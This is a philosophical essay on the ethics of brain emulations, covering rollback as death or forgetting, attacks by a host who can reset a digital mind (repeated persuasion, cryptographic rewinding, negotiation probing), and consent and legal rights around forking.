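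This would matter to an honest host as well as a dishonest one. Operators sometimes run an important program on two machines in case one fails. If Bostrom is right, running Ana this way while she has a toothache would produce two experiences of toothache. His reasoning also seems to cover an exact re-run, in which the same states occur again later. He finds it absurd that your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because another brain had already gone through those states. By the same reasoning, an exact re-run of Ana's dinner would produce a second experience of it.

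Unification would be little help to the firm in any case, because it applies only while two minds are in exactly the same state. The copy's state began to differ from Ana's when the copy read her first letter.

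## Is rolling someone back a kind of death, or only forgetting?

A host can wrong Ana without running a second copy of her. Suppose he stops her after the dinner, at state 4, and restarts her from state 2. Her sister's good morning is still fresh in her mind, and she doesn't know she has been out. No firm has her file and no second woman remembers her childhood, but Ana has still lost part of her life. It is hard to tell whether she has only forgotten it or someone has died.

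The answer seems to depend on how far back the host goes. Ana loses half a sentence and the thought behind it in a rollback of one minute, and the dinner and whatever she decided on the way home in a rollback of one day. After a rollback of ten years, the woman who wakes has never met Ana's husband, rejects some of Ana's firmest opinions and wonders why her sister looks so old.

On the amnesia reading, Ana survives all three rollbacks, with memory gaps of different sizes. On the death reading, the Ana who lived through the erased period stops existing, and an earlier version of her takes her place. On the graded reading, the loss grows with how much the host erases, so losing a minute hardly matters, while losing ten years is much of the way to dying.

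Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, leans towards seeing rollback as a matter of degree. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that death is usually bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it always ends experience and identity irreversibly. Sandberg calls it a partial death when an emulation dies and is restored without its latest memories, because only some of these harms occur.

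In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person with ordinary human feelings who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, running from a five-month-old backup. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Her friend Alaleh tells her what she missed, and she has to retake a knitting course. If the backup had been ten years old, her friends would have lost much more. If it dated from when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into a quite different woman, and Schwitzgebel thinks this would be much more like death.

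### Parfit's sleeping pill

Parfit had some experience of a small rollback. In a passage that Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, reprints for his students, Parfit describes sleeping pills that he had really taken. Someone who takes one may stay awake for an hour and remember nothing of the second half of that hour the next day. (Parfit calls this retrograde amnesia. Doctors would call it anterograde, because the pill comes before the events that it blots out.)

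During that half-hour, Parfit is on what he calls a psychological branch-line. He remembers his past as usual, but the man who wakes tomorrow will carry on from before the half-hour began. If Parfit now solves a problem that has been worrying him, deciding what to do is not enough, because tomorrow's man won't know what he decided. Parfit has to write him a letter, as he would to somebody else. He once found such a letter under his razor, with no memory of writing it.

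Ana at dinner is on a branch-line too, since the woman who wakes will carry on from state 2. Parfit used the pill to make another case less frightening. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines a scanner that sends his blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica of him, but damages his heart on Earth. He will die within days, and the replica will live for another forty years. Parfit thinks his prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would think them almost as bad as ordinary death. As Speaks explains the comparison, nobody is terrified of taking the pill, and remembering the lost half-hour the next day would make it only a little better, so the man on Earth should feel much the same about his last few days.

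People may instead be calm about the pill because the same brain takes it and wakes up afterwards. The forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* expresses this doubt about backups. It describes a brain scan taken before a lava-rafting trip that ends in a fatal accident, and expresses indifference to whether somebody similar exists afterwards. Ana has no brain that persists through a rollback. She may run on the same machine before and after, but the host has overwritten her state.

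However, the view that rollback is death is harder to accept for short rollbacks. If every rollback kills, then a power cut that sets Ana back half a second kills her as surely as one that sets her back ten years. Hardly anyone would mourn the half-second. A defender could say that only long rollbacks kill, but would then have to specify how long a rollback must be to count as death.

Parfit argues that no such line exists, though his example is surgery. He imagines surgeons replacing some of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. If they replace a few, he wakes up with a taste for acting. If they replace them all, the woman who wakes is a replica of Garbo with no connection to him. It is hard to believe that one operation leaves him alive and the next, which replaces a few more cells and changes one more trait, kills him. We could draw a line for convenience, but it would be irrational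 to think the case on one side as good as survival and the case on the other as bad as death.

The same reasoning applies to time. It is hard to believe that Ana would survive a rollback of 1,000 days but die in one of 1,001. Someone who believes in souls can still hold that a hidden line separates survival from death, and Parfit grants that this position is coherent. Everyone else has good reason to treat survival as a matter of degree.

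### Copies that last an afternoon

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of brain emulations, or ems, who would go through this all the time. Most of them are temporary copies, which he calls spurs, that live just long enough to finish a short task.

Suppose Ana pauses herself at nine in the morning and starts a spur, who writes a report and stops at five. Ana then resumes from her nine o'clock state. Computationally, this is the same as if she had written the report herself and then been rolled back eight hours.

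Hanson asks whether the end of a spur is like death or like forgetting a party. Someone who expects to drink too much to remember an evening doesn't usually think of that as anyone's death, though he may think the party slightly less worth attending because he won't remember it. By this comparison, the spur should ask whether it minds forgetting the afternoon rather than whether it is about to die.

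The party comparison makes the spur's situation look better than it is. The guest enjoys himself, while the spur spends the rest of its existence on a report. The guest also wakes up with a headache and perhaps a stranger's phone number in his pocket. Most importantly, he chose to drink, and after enough drinks nobody can prevent the forgetting, whereas Ana's host could still spare her at any moment before he loads the old snapshot.

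In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky imagines a conversation between a spur, or temporary copy, and its original. You order a copy to help with a deadline, go to sleep, and wake up in a hotel room as the copy. Your original explains that you'll write half the report, have dinner with your favourite people, go to sleep, and then carry on living as the original, without today's memories. You answer that this "might be dying". The original replies that any normal night could equally well be the end of one person and the beginning of another with the same memories.

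Karnofsky takes this reply seriously. In *What counts as death* he defends "constant replacement", the view that a person ends every moment and a successor takes over. He suggests that doubters try believing it for a week. He expects the terror to fade, because concern for one's future selves would lead to much the same decisions as fear of ending. But even if he is right, the spur can care about its successor and still notice that this successor will know nothing of the afternoon.

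If spurs did become common, their calm would be weak evidence that nothing bad happens to them. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that easy copying would make values evolve until most uploads valued life even when it was hard or short. People who dread being a spur would make few spurs, so after enough rounds of copying, almost everyone would be relaxed about it, whether or not the dread had been reasonable.

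### How much does the later self lose?

The graded reading needs a way to measure the loss. Jeff McMahan proposed one for ordinary deaths in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). A newborn who dies loses more years than a woman of twenty, yet most people think the woman's death is worse for her. McMahan explains this by what he calls time-relative interests. The strength of a person's present interest in her future depends on how good that future would be and how closely her present mind is connected with the mind she would have then. The newborn has hardly any such connection to the adult it would become, so its present interest in that future is weak.

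For a rollback, we can turn this into a rough formula, though McMahan did not write it himself. Let F be the value of the future that Ana would have from state 4 if the host left her alone. Let F′ be the value of the future that the restored woman will have. Let r be the strength of Ana's connection to the restored woman, from 0 for a stranger to 1 for herself. Then

Ana's loss = F − r × F′

Suppose both futures contain forty good years. If one day's rollback leaves r at 0.999, Ana loses the equivalent of about two weeks. If ten years' rollback leaves r at 0.6, she loses the equivalent of sixteen years. These values of r are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. They would depend on what happened in the erased time as well as its length. Erasing a day in bed with a cold would barely lower r, but erasing the day Ana lost her faith might lower it a lot.

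The formula also leaves open which connections count towards r, and people can disagree about this. Nothing Ana thinks at dinner influences the woman who wakes. They are alike only because both came from state 2. Someone who counts only connections that run forward from the later Ana would set r to zero even for a one-minute rollback, and would again conclude that rollback is a kind of death. Parfit's pill makes this look too strict because, apart from the letter and the brain, the man writing the letter is connected with tomorrow's man only through the half-hour before. McMahan himself could appeal to the brain, since he thinks a person survives only while enough of the same brain keeps working. Applying his measure to Ana means using it without his theory of survival.

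A host could avoid most of the loss by keeping a snapshot of state 4. According to Hanson's book, ems could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of experience. The later Ana would then be on pause, and calling her dead would be premature. But somebody would have to restart her one day. If the restored woman has lived for a year by then, replacing her with the later Ana would erase that year, and running both would be a fork.

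### What forgetting leaves out

Doctors erase short stretches of patients' experience every day. They often give a sedative such as midazolam before a colonoscopy. The patient may be awake enough to answer questions or complain of pain and remember nothing afterwards, but few patients think that someone died during the procedure.

A rollback removes more than the sedative does. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his palm and shaking hands with a woman who had severe amnesia. She soon forgot the incident, but later she refused to take his hand and couldn't explain why. Ordinary amnesia can leave habits and fears in place. A rollback leaves nothing from the erased period, so a restored Ana would shake the hand again.

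Forgetting also doesn't undo what happened. Elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday and was made to forget it, or will have one hour of it later today. He hopes it was yesterday. Most of us would hope so too, since we care more about future pain than past pain. But if it was yesterday, his life contains nine more hours of pain than if the surgery is still to come. Similarly, a host who hurts Ana and then rolls her back has still hurt her, even though she doesn't remember it.

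The rest of the world is also not rolled back. Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, and the restored Shriya, who remembers only up to March, dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps go, though not if the backup were five years old. He also asks whether she should go to prison for a crime committed in July. She could argue that nobody would blame a duplicate started from the backup in March for what the other Shriya did in July, and that her own case differs only because she was started later. A commenter on the essay objected that Shriya could then escape punishment by restoring herself, much as McCoy could by replicating himself in Walker's story. That is a good reason to punish someone who arranges her own rollback. If a host rolled Ana back against her will, she was not trying to escape punishment, though her victim would still want the money back.

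Rollback makes relationships lopsided. Suppose that at dinner Ana forgave her sister for an old betrayal. The next morning the sister is affectionate and Ana is as cold as ever. Only the sister remembers the forgiveness, and she can decide whether to tell Ana about it. Even the kindly Alaleh tells Shriya only "selected details" of what she missed. Ana must rely on other people for her own recent history, and some of them may have reasons to edit it.

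Parfit could protect himself with a letter because the pill did not change his surroundings. Ana might not have that option. If she lives in a virtual house on the host's computer, the host can roll back the house too, along with any letter she left there. And if he doesn't warn her about the rollback, she has no reason to write one.

### When a rollback might help

Some people would want to be rolled back. An error might damage Ana's stored state and leave her confused and in constant pain. An attacker might traumatise her, or a cult might spend a week breaking down her judgement. Schwitzgebel imagines that the restored Shriya sinks into a depression that won't lift. She ends her life in the hope that a version of her from before the depression will find a happier way forward, and he leaves open whether this is suicide.

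The formula above explains why these cases look different. If damage has left the later Ana with only misery ahead, F is very low, and even a weak connection to a restored woman with a good future makes the rollback a gain. The formula also gives a reason to act quickly. An hour after an assault, a rollback would erase almost nothing else, whereas a year later it would also erase Ana's recovery, her new friendships and whatever she had come to think about the assault. However, an hour after an assault is a very bad time to ask anyone to make this decision.

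A rollback is also a poor remedy for manipulation, because it returns Ana to the state in which the cult's methods worked on her, and somebody would have to warn her. A woman who escapes a cult in the ordinary way remembers how it drew her in and can recognise the next one, but the restored Ana would have to rely on what others told her. If she were rolled back after an assault, she also couldn't testify about it from memory, so an attacker might well want her rolled back.

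### Who can agree to it?

Suppose that on Sunday Ana signs an instruction for the host to roll her back to that day if she joins the cult during the week. By Saturday she has joined and is happy, and she begs the host not to roll her back.

Similarly, some people with bipolar disorder sign a Ulysses contract, which asks doctors to treat them in their next manic episode even if they refuse at the time. One test of whether the doctors were right is whether the patient approves after recovering, when she remembers both signing and refusing. This test is worthless for Ana because the person who objected is no longer there after the rollback. The woman who wakes is the one who signed, and she has no memory of Saturday, so of course she approves.

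Advance directives for dementia are a closer comparison. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy every day. If she had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment in that condition, Dworkin thought doctors should respect it, because only the earlier Margo could judge what would make her life as a whole go well. The lawyer Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors are treating the contented patient, who may no longer care about what her earlier self cared about.

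Even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument gives little reason to hold Ana to her instruction on Saturday. Margo's directive takes effect because she can no longer decide for herself, and a patient who still can is free to revoke hers. The Ana who would lose the week usually knows more than the Ana who signed, including what that week was like. The instruction should therefore count only if damage or manipulation has left Saturday's Ana unable to decide. Joining a group that Sunday's Ana despised doesn't prove that it has. Someone independent would have to judge whether she can still decide, and that person could hardly be the host.

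Karnofsky's sketch of a temporary copy shows that this conflict can arise without anyone's mind changing. The copy has the same values as the person who ordered it the day before, and it objects only because it is the copy. When the original protests that they both signed up for this, the copy replies that it wanted to make a copy, not to be one. The company then offers it a slower life in a community of retired copies, or a permanent life at full speed, on condition that neither of them makes a temporary copy again. These terms are decent because they place the burden of a change of mind on both parties and do not force the copy to end.

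If the later Ana asks for the rollback herself, she is giving up her own memories, so her consent matters most. She is also deciding for the restored woman, who will wake to debts and promises she knows nothing about. People do this to their future selves whenever they borrow money, and that comparison is probably good enough for a day's rollback. It isn't good enough for ten years, because the restored woman might have to live with a child who knows her as his mother and whom she has never seen. It would help to know what Ana said about such a rollback when the host took the snapshot, and whether anyone has promised to look after the restored woman and the child. Doctors are wary of a depressed patient's request to die, and a depressed person's request to lose ten years deserves similar caution.

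The restored Ana cannot remember whether she agreed. Even if the host shows her a consent form with her digital signature, he may have rolled her back repeatedly until she signed.

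## What can an attacker do with a mind he can reset?

Suppose the host wants Ana to sign away all control over her snapshots, and she would refuse almost any way he asked. He saves her at state 2, makes his case and hears her refuse. Then he loads state 2 again and makes the case differently. As far as Ana knows, he is asking for the first time. Christiano describes this attack in *Secure homes for digital people*, where an attacker exposes a snapshot to a billion different inputs until one gets the response he wants. The host only needs to see Ana's answers and have enough computing time, so the attack can work even if he doesn't understand her mind and can't read her file.

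### Asking a million times

Repeating the same words to the same snapshot would only produce the same refusal, so the host has to vary something, such as the argument, his tone or the hour at which he calls. Say that he has an enormous list of possible approaches, and that one in a million of them would get a yes from Ana in state 2. If he picks from the list at random, each try fails with probability 0.999999. The probability that a million tries all fail is

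0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

so he gets his signature with a probability of about 63 per cent. Three million tries would raise this to 95 per cent, and Christiano's billion would make it practically certain.

The host needs far fewer tries if he can break the request into steps and take a new snapshot after each one succeeds. Perhaps he first has to get Ana to stay on the line, then to discuss her snapshots, and then to sign. If each step succeeds once in a thousand tries, all three succeed in a row only once in a billion. With the new snapshots, he never has to repeat a step that has already worked, so each step takes a thousand tries on average and all three take about 3,000.

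| The host's method | Average number of conversations | Total time, at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step that works once in a million tries | 1,000,000 | 19 years |
| Three steps, starting again after every failure | About 1,000,000,000 | 19,000 years |
| Three steps, saving after every success | 3,000 | 3 weeks |

The times assume one machine that runs Ana at ordinary human speed. A thousand machines could get through the nineteen years of conversation in a week. In general, if there are k steps and each works with probability p, an attacker who starts again after every failure needs about 1/p^k tries, while one who saves after every success needs about k/p. Christiano therefore worries that even if he were cautious in most situations, an attacker would only have to find one in which he wasn't, and escalate from there.

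These sums assume that a failed try doesn't change the odds of the next one. This is false for people who remember, because a woman who has just refused twice is on her guard. It is much closer to true for Ana, who starts each try in exactly the same state. But the host remembers, so he can drop the approaches that annoyed her and refine the ones that nearly worked. He would probably need fewer tries than the formula gives. The three-step sum also assumes that it doesn't matter how he got each yes. If an odd turn of phrase won her over at the first step but left her uneasy, the second step could be harder. He could then go back one snapshot and look for a yes that doesn't leave her uneasy.

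An average of one in a million can also hide large differences between people. Suppose one person in a thousand would give in to one approach in a thousand, and everybody else would refuse every approach on the list. Averaged over everyone, the chance per try is still one in a million. But a million tries on somebody picked at random would now succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent. The host could also move on to somebody else after ten thousand tries, because a susceptible person would almost certainly have given in by then.

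So a person who would never yield is safe from this kind of search, however long it goes on. But Ana has no good way to find out whether she is such a person, and she would have to be one in every snapshot the host holds. She might refuse everything on a quiet morning but agree to something after a funeral or a third glass of wine, and the host chooses which snapshot to run.

### Limits that depend on memory

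Password guessing is a long-standing version of this problem in computer security. In *Memoir*, Parno, Lorch and colleagues use the term "rollback attack" for restarting a protected program from a snapshot that is genuine but out of date. One of their examples is a program that protects a secret with a short password and a long one, and accepts only the long one after three wrong guesses at the short one. The program stores the count of wrong guesses in its own state, so an attacker who restores an old snapshot after every second guess can try all the short passwords.

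Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, demonstrated an attack of this kind on an iPhone 5c. The phone makes its user wait longer and longer after repeated wrong passcodes, and the owner can set it to erase everything after ten. Skorobogatov got round the limit on guesses by restoring a saved copy of the phone's memory, although the director of the FBI had told reporters earlier that year that this method didn't work.

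A cloud provider is better placed than a phone thief to reset a machine, because taking snapshots is part of its job. Many companies rent virtual machines, which are computers imitated in software, and the provider can pause, save and restart them for maintenance. Xia, Liu and colleagues point out in *Defending against VM Rollback Attack* that a hostile provider could restore a machine after each password guess without the customer noticing. It could also undo a security decision. If the customer had blocked somebody from reading her files, restoring an earlier snapshot would let that person back in.

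Ana's caution depends on memory too. She might put up with one prying question from a stranger, turn wary at the second and hang up at the third. If she is rolled back to before the first question, she forgets that he has asked any, and he can ask the third without making her hang up. And if she learned last week that a colleague passes on whatever she tells him, rolling her back to the week before makes her trust him again.

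Parno and colleagues also describe a database that releases averages from private records, such as patients' blood counts. It adds random noise to every answer so that nobody can work out one patient's result. An attacker with enough answers could average the noise away, so the database has a budget and stops answering when it runs out, but a rollback refills the budget. People ration their answers in a similar way, if less exactly. Ana may not mind telling an acquaintance roughly what she earns, or which part of town she lives in, but she would stop if he kept asking.

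An exact re-run gives the attacker none of this. As Parno and colleagues note, a deterministic program given the same input from the same snapshot reveals nothing new. The attacker learns more only if he changes the input.

### Two answers to one commitment

A host who can reset Ana can also extract a secret that she doesn't tell him in any branch. Suppose she has memorised a secret number and uses it as a key to prove her identity with the Schnorr identification scheme, which lets her show that she knows the number without revealing it. *Digital Signatures Based on Discrete Logarithms* (Galbraith, 2012) describes the scheme.

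Real versions use numbers up to hundreds of digits long, but small ones show how it works. The arithmetic here is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after every eleven steps, so arithmetic on the exponents is modulo 11. Ana's secret is 7. Her public key is 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23. Anyone could recover 7 from 13 by trial and error, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the secret with the large numbers in real use.

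1. Ana picks a random number, 3, and sends the host 2^3 = 8. This is her commitment.
2. The host sends her a challenge, 2.
3. She multiplies her secret by the challenge and adds her random number. This gives 3 + 7 × 2 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11, so she answers 6.
4. The host checks that 2^6 equals 8 × 13^2 modulo 23. Both come to 18, so he accepts that she knows the secret.

The answer 6 does not give the secret away, because the random number hides it. Whatever Ana's secret was, some random number would have made her answer 6. (With numbers this small the host could work out the random number from the commitment, but with real ones he couldn't.)

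But the host saved Ana just after step 1, when she had already chosen 3. He loads that snapshot and sends the challenge 5. Ana answers 3 + 7 × 5 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. If we write k for her random number and a for her secret, the host now has two equations:

6 = k + 2a (modulo 11)

5 = k + 5a (modulo 11)

He subtracts the second from the first, and k disappears:

a = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3) = 7 (modulo 11)

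Dividing by −3 modulo 11 requires the number that gives 1 when multiplied by −3. That number is 7, because −3 × 7 = −21, which is one more than −22, a multiple of 11. The host now has Ana's secret and can impersonate her. She was not careless in either branch, since in each she answered only one challenge, using what looked to her like a fresh random number.

Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues show in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks* that the problem goes well beyond Schnorr. Many identification schemes are "proofs of knowledge", in which knowing a secret means that a procedure allowed to reset the person could extract the secret from her. Any scheme that proves Ana's knowledge in this sense therefore fails against somebody who really can reset her. Galbraith uses rewinding as an imaginary step in a proof that impostors can't pass the test, but Ana's host can actually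 carry out that step.

Bellare and colleagues were thinking of smartcards, which a thief might reset by disconnecting the battery. They also found ways of proving identity that stay secure despite resets. In one, the card signs whatever document the checker chooses, using a method that always gives the same signature for the same document, so there is no random number for the attacker to exploit. Resets therefore don't defeat cryptography in general. Ana could protect her key by choosing the right scheme, but she has no comparable way to protect what she says in conversation.

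### When the dice repeat

Computers can leak secrets by reusing random numbers, even when nobody is probing them. For *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek ran web browsers and servers inside virtual machines and started them several times from one snapshot. Some of the programs had collected their random numbers before the snapshot and used them afterwards, so they used the same numbers after each restart.

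When a browser opens a secure connection, it may choose a random secret and send it, encrypted, to the website. In all three trials, Firefox sent the same secret to two different servers. Whoever ran one server could then have decrypted traffic he intercepted on its way to the other. Moving the mouse far enough prevented the repetition, because Firefox drew fresh randomness from mouse movements. Some people run their browser in a virtual machine because security experts recommend it, so that they can return to a clean snapshot after an infection.

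The Apache web server had a worse problem. It signed messages with a method called DSA, in which two signatures made with the same random number reveal the signing key, much as Ana's two answers revealed hers. Ristenpart and Yilek ran five trials in each set-up and compared every pair of trials, ten pairs in all. With one brand of virtual-machine software, all ten pairs repeated the random number. With the other, zero to six pairs did, depending on the set-up. These samples are small, but an attacker who sees one repetition can work out the key and keep it.

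Even fresh random numbers from the operating system may repeat after a rollback, because the snapshot includes the operating system. According to *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014), Linux's random number generator sometimes produced the same bits every time it resumed from a given snapshot. Linux 5.18 therefore added a driver that reacts when the host's software announces that it has restored or duplicated a virtual machine. Jason Donenfeld, a Linux developer, called this probably the best general solution. It works only if the host is honest, because a host attacking Ana would leave out the announcement.

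An emulated brain might well need random numbers to imitate the noise in living nerve cells. If the random number generator is part of Ana's saved state, it produces the same noise after every reset, and if the noise comes from outside, the host supplies it. Either way, she can't protect herself by making random choices.

### What the host gains

Some attacks work even if Ana has no weakness. Suppose she is selling a flat and would accept any final offer of at least 412,000 euros. The buyer, who is paying the host, knows only that her minimum is between 300,000 and 500,000. In the first rehearsal he makes a final offer of 400,000, and she refuses. The host reloads the snapshot, the buyer offers 450,000, and she accepts. By halving the range each time, they can find her minimum to within 1,000 euros in eight rehearsals. In the ninth conversation, the only one Ana remembers, the buyer makes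 a single offer just above her minimum. She loses almost everything she could have gained by bargaining, even though she made no mistakes.

Interrogation works in a similar way. Christiano points out that he might have revealed something to the outside world and not remember it, because somebody has since reset him. After an ordinary leak the victim can change a password or warn a friend, but Ana doesn't know that anything has leaked. The host can be kind to her in one branch and threaten her in the next, and the woman he finally lets continue has experienced neither. He can also collect a little information from each branch. Ana may feel that any single answer is harmless, but twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

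If the host can't read her encrypted file, he has a further reason to question her, since she might reveal the code herself. Christiano worries that somebody could persuade him to output his own source code, particularly if they could rewind and replay him. The attacker would need to succeed only once, because he could then run the unprotected code however he liked. Christiano suggests that he might deny himself the ability to inspect his own code, but still expects that enough persuasion could get him into trouble.

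Repeated resets produce the answer the host wants, which may not be the truth. He can check a password by typing it in, but he can't check a confession that way. If he resets Ana until she confesses to a theft, she may be innocent, and the recording will contain only the conversation in which she confessed. Similarly, the signature he wanted at the start looks the same whether she agreed on the three-thousandth try or freely on the first. Anyone who knows that Ana's host can reset her therefore has a reason to doubt her contracts, including the ones she means. She may find it hard to borrow money or be believed as a witness even if her host has never reset her.

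The host can also make Ana work for nothing. He wakes her on Monday morning, rested and willing, gives her a report to write and promises to pay her on Friday. Every evening he keeps the report and reloads Monday's snapshot. Ana never reaches Friday, so she never finds out that he doesn't pay and has no reason to stop. Hanson's spurs, which are copies made for a short task, also lose their memories of the work, but they are copied from people who knew the arrangement. The host can try many ways of describing the task and keep the one that gets the best work out of her. Ana doesn't get better at the job, though, because each reset erases what she learned that day. For longer work he would probably train her for a month and then save a new snapshot to reuse.

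The firm that bought Ana's file could do all of this too, and so could a thief. A Gizmodo article that quotes Sandberg lists illegal copying and bootlegging among the risks to digital minds.

### If computers were secure

How many strangers could get hold of a mind like Ana's depends partly on how easy it is to break into computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger of emulation is closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if the owners of processor time can keep control of it. If processor time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. Theft would matter more than it does today because a thief who had a few snapshots could use the stolen computing power to run a workforce.

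Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the case for openness also depends on whether people can keep the computers that run emulations secure. If they can, publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing may make it more dangerous. They lean tentatively towards the first view, and so towards open research. They also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow processors would also give Ana some protection by making a million conversations very expensive, though an attacker might still pay for three thousand.

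Secure computers would protect Ana from thieves, but not from her host. In Eckersley and Sandberg's safer case, property rights in processor time are enforceable. The host owns the processor that runs Ana, so those rights would be his. The better he secures his machine against other people, the harder it is for anyone to find out how often he has reset her.

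## What rights over forking might a person want?

A host who owns the processor can reset Ana or sell her file unless she has rights against him. The most obvious is a right to refuse to be copied. But she might one day want a copy made on her own terms, and a law that banned all copying would prevent that.

### Refusing and demanding

In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano mostly asks for a power to refuse, which extends beyond copying and rollback. He would live in a virtual home, control every detail of it, and decide whether and how to hear anyone who called. He could visit worlds on other people's servers, where the server determines what he sees and feels, but he could set limits on this and get home quickly. Nobody else could tamper directly with his mind or his simulated body. Christiano would build the home into the same protected program as the person, so if someone stole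 a copy of Ana, the copy could still refuse contact with the thief.

Christiano also wants to be able to pause himself for as long as he likes, including permanently. For Ana, a right to end her life would have to cover her old snapshots. If she stopped herself at state 4 and the host still had state 2, he could restart her from it, and she might not remember wanting to stop. Some hosts would prefer this, and could make her life so unpleasant that she ended it, then run a more obliging snapshot.

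Choosing to be forked is different because it requires somebody else's computer, and Christiano doesn't claim a right to make anyone run his copy. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation but can't make a surgeon perform one.

Ana is in the same position even if she never forks. Nothing on Christiano's list obliges anyone to keep her running, and he accepts that a hostile operator could still kill her early. The Gizmodo article asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. A host who ran Ana at a hundredth of normal speed would violate none of her rights to refuse, and she wouldn't feel any slower. But three hours of her experience would take twelve and a half days in the outside world, so she couldn't share a dinner with her sister. A right to run at a decent speed might be worth more to Ana than any of the others, but somebody would have to pay for the computing.

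Ana may also want to set conditions when she permits a copy. She could require that the copy work only for a named hospital, and that the hospital let the copy talk to her every evening. Conditions that restrict the hospital are easy to defend, but a condition that the copy must work for ten years is harder to defend, because the copy is a person who may change her mind.

### Terms agreed before the fork

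The online story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* sketches what such conditions might look like. Its narrator, LoadBear, is the emulation of a man who died in 2028. By 2040 his running copies have published his first snapshot for anyone to use, because the more people keep a copy, the less likely he is to disappear altogether.

Whoever starts a LoadBear may charge him for the computing time, so he begins life in debt. The debt must be reasonable, and he must have a reasonable chance of paying it off or else go free. The user may slow him down but may not torture him, and needs his consent to edit him or roll him back. Consent given while drunk doesn't count. If the user gets tired of him, the recommendation is to pause him and store the file, or find somebody else who will. The user must also give him uncensored contact with at least one of seven outside bodies, including the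 Government of Canada and a network of other LoadBears.

The contact rule lets a copy check whether the user is keeping to the terms. If he can't reach anybody outside, he knows the user has broken them and stops cooperating. LoadBear also argues that a worker who hopes to earn something does better work than one who only hopes to avoid punishment. These incentives would probably restrain an ordinary business, but not a host who was willing to fake the outside world or to reset each LoadBear who refused until one cooperated. In the story, 2,387 copies are running and another 182 have missed their check-in, about one in fourteen of those known to the network, which has no way to count unannounced copies.

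The Instrument has another weakness, which LoadBear doesn't discuss. The published snapshot records the man as he was when he died, before the terms existed. Each new copy wakes up and learns from a prepared script that he has an agreement. Copies who had been running for some time made it on behalf of an earlier self who had never seen it. Ana could avoid this by signing before the host takes the snapshot, so that both women would remember signing.

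In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, even those as capable as a human adult. Somebody might engineer the consent, or an unusually compliant person might agree freely and then copy himself to meet demand, until his copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman would therefore avoid creating any mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

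### A house, a debt and a husband

Suppose Ana is married to Marco, owns a house worth 300,000 euros and has an unsecured bank loan of 100,000. Years ago she stole a painting, and nobody found out. She chooses to fork so that one of her can take a job in Lima while the other stays at home. The host starts both from the same snapshot at the same moment, so neither has a better claim to be the original. One takes the name Bea and the other Clara.

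Sandberg raised several of the resulting legal questions with Live Science, including whether a contract binds both copies, what happens to a marriage, and whether copies start with equal shares of the original's property. He left them open. A reasonable starting point is that Ana's fork shouldn't make anyone worse off who hadn't agreed to it.

On that principle, Bea and Clara can each take half of the house, or divide it in another way they agreed beforehand. But if they could also divide the loan as they liked, Bea could take the house while Clara took the debt and went bankrupt. Together they would have 300,000 euros, although Ana was worth only 200,000, and the bank would have lost the other 100,000. The law could prevent this by letting the bank collect its 100,000 from either woman. If Bea paid it all, she could claim 50,000 back from Clara.

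Debts that Clara runs up later in Lima should be hers alone. LoadBear describes clans of copies that pay one another's debts, but they can do so safely because they work hard to prevent unauthorised copying. If Ana were liable for every copy of her, a thief could start one, borrow in its name and leave her to repay the loan.

Other contracts work similarly. If Ana had promised to teach a ten-week course, the school should get one teacher and pay one salary. A pension for life is more awkward, because the insurer set its price for one life and would now be paying two women. Halving each woman's payments would help, but the insurer might still have to pay until both had died. Professional qualifications are simpler. In LoadBear's world, many colleges won't accept that a copy of somebody who passed their tests is as qualified as the person who took them. This seems wrong if the copying came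 after the test, because a qualification such as a medical licence certifies an ability that both women have.

Marco married Ana, who has since forked into Bea and Clara, and both remember the wedding. If both automatically become his wives, Ana has changed his marriage without asking him, and if neither does, she has in effect divorced him. Ana and Marco could have agreed in advance that only Bea would stay married to him. That agreement could settle Clara's legal status, and perhaps her claim on the house, but just after the fork she would love him as much as Bea does and would still mind losing him. Marco might offer to fork as well, which would give each woman a husband if all four agreed, but nobody could reasonably require him to.

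If Ana steals a painting and then forks, both women should answer for the theft. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we already hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and that two recent copies may be more closely related than a man is to himself decades earlier. The owner should get the painting back once, and any compensation once. The prison sentence is harder to decide, because if the term is a year and each woman serves it, one theft leads to two years in prison. But each remembers committing the theft, and neither would serve longer than Ana would have without forking. Giving them six months each would let a thief shorten her sentence by forking before the trial, and jailing only one would let the other keep the benefit of the crime.

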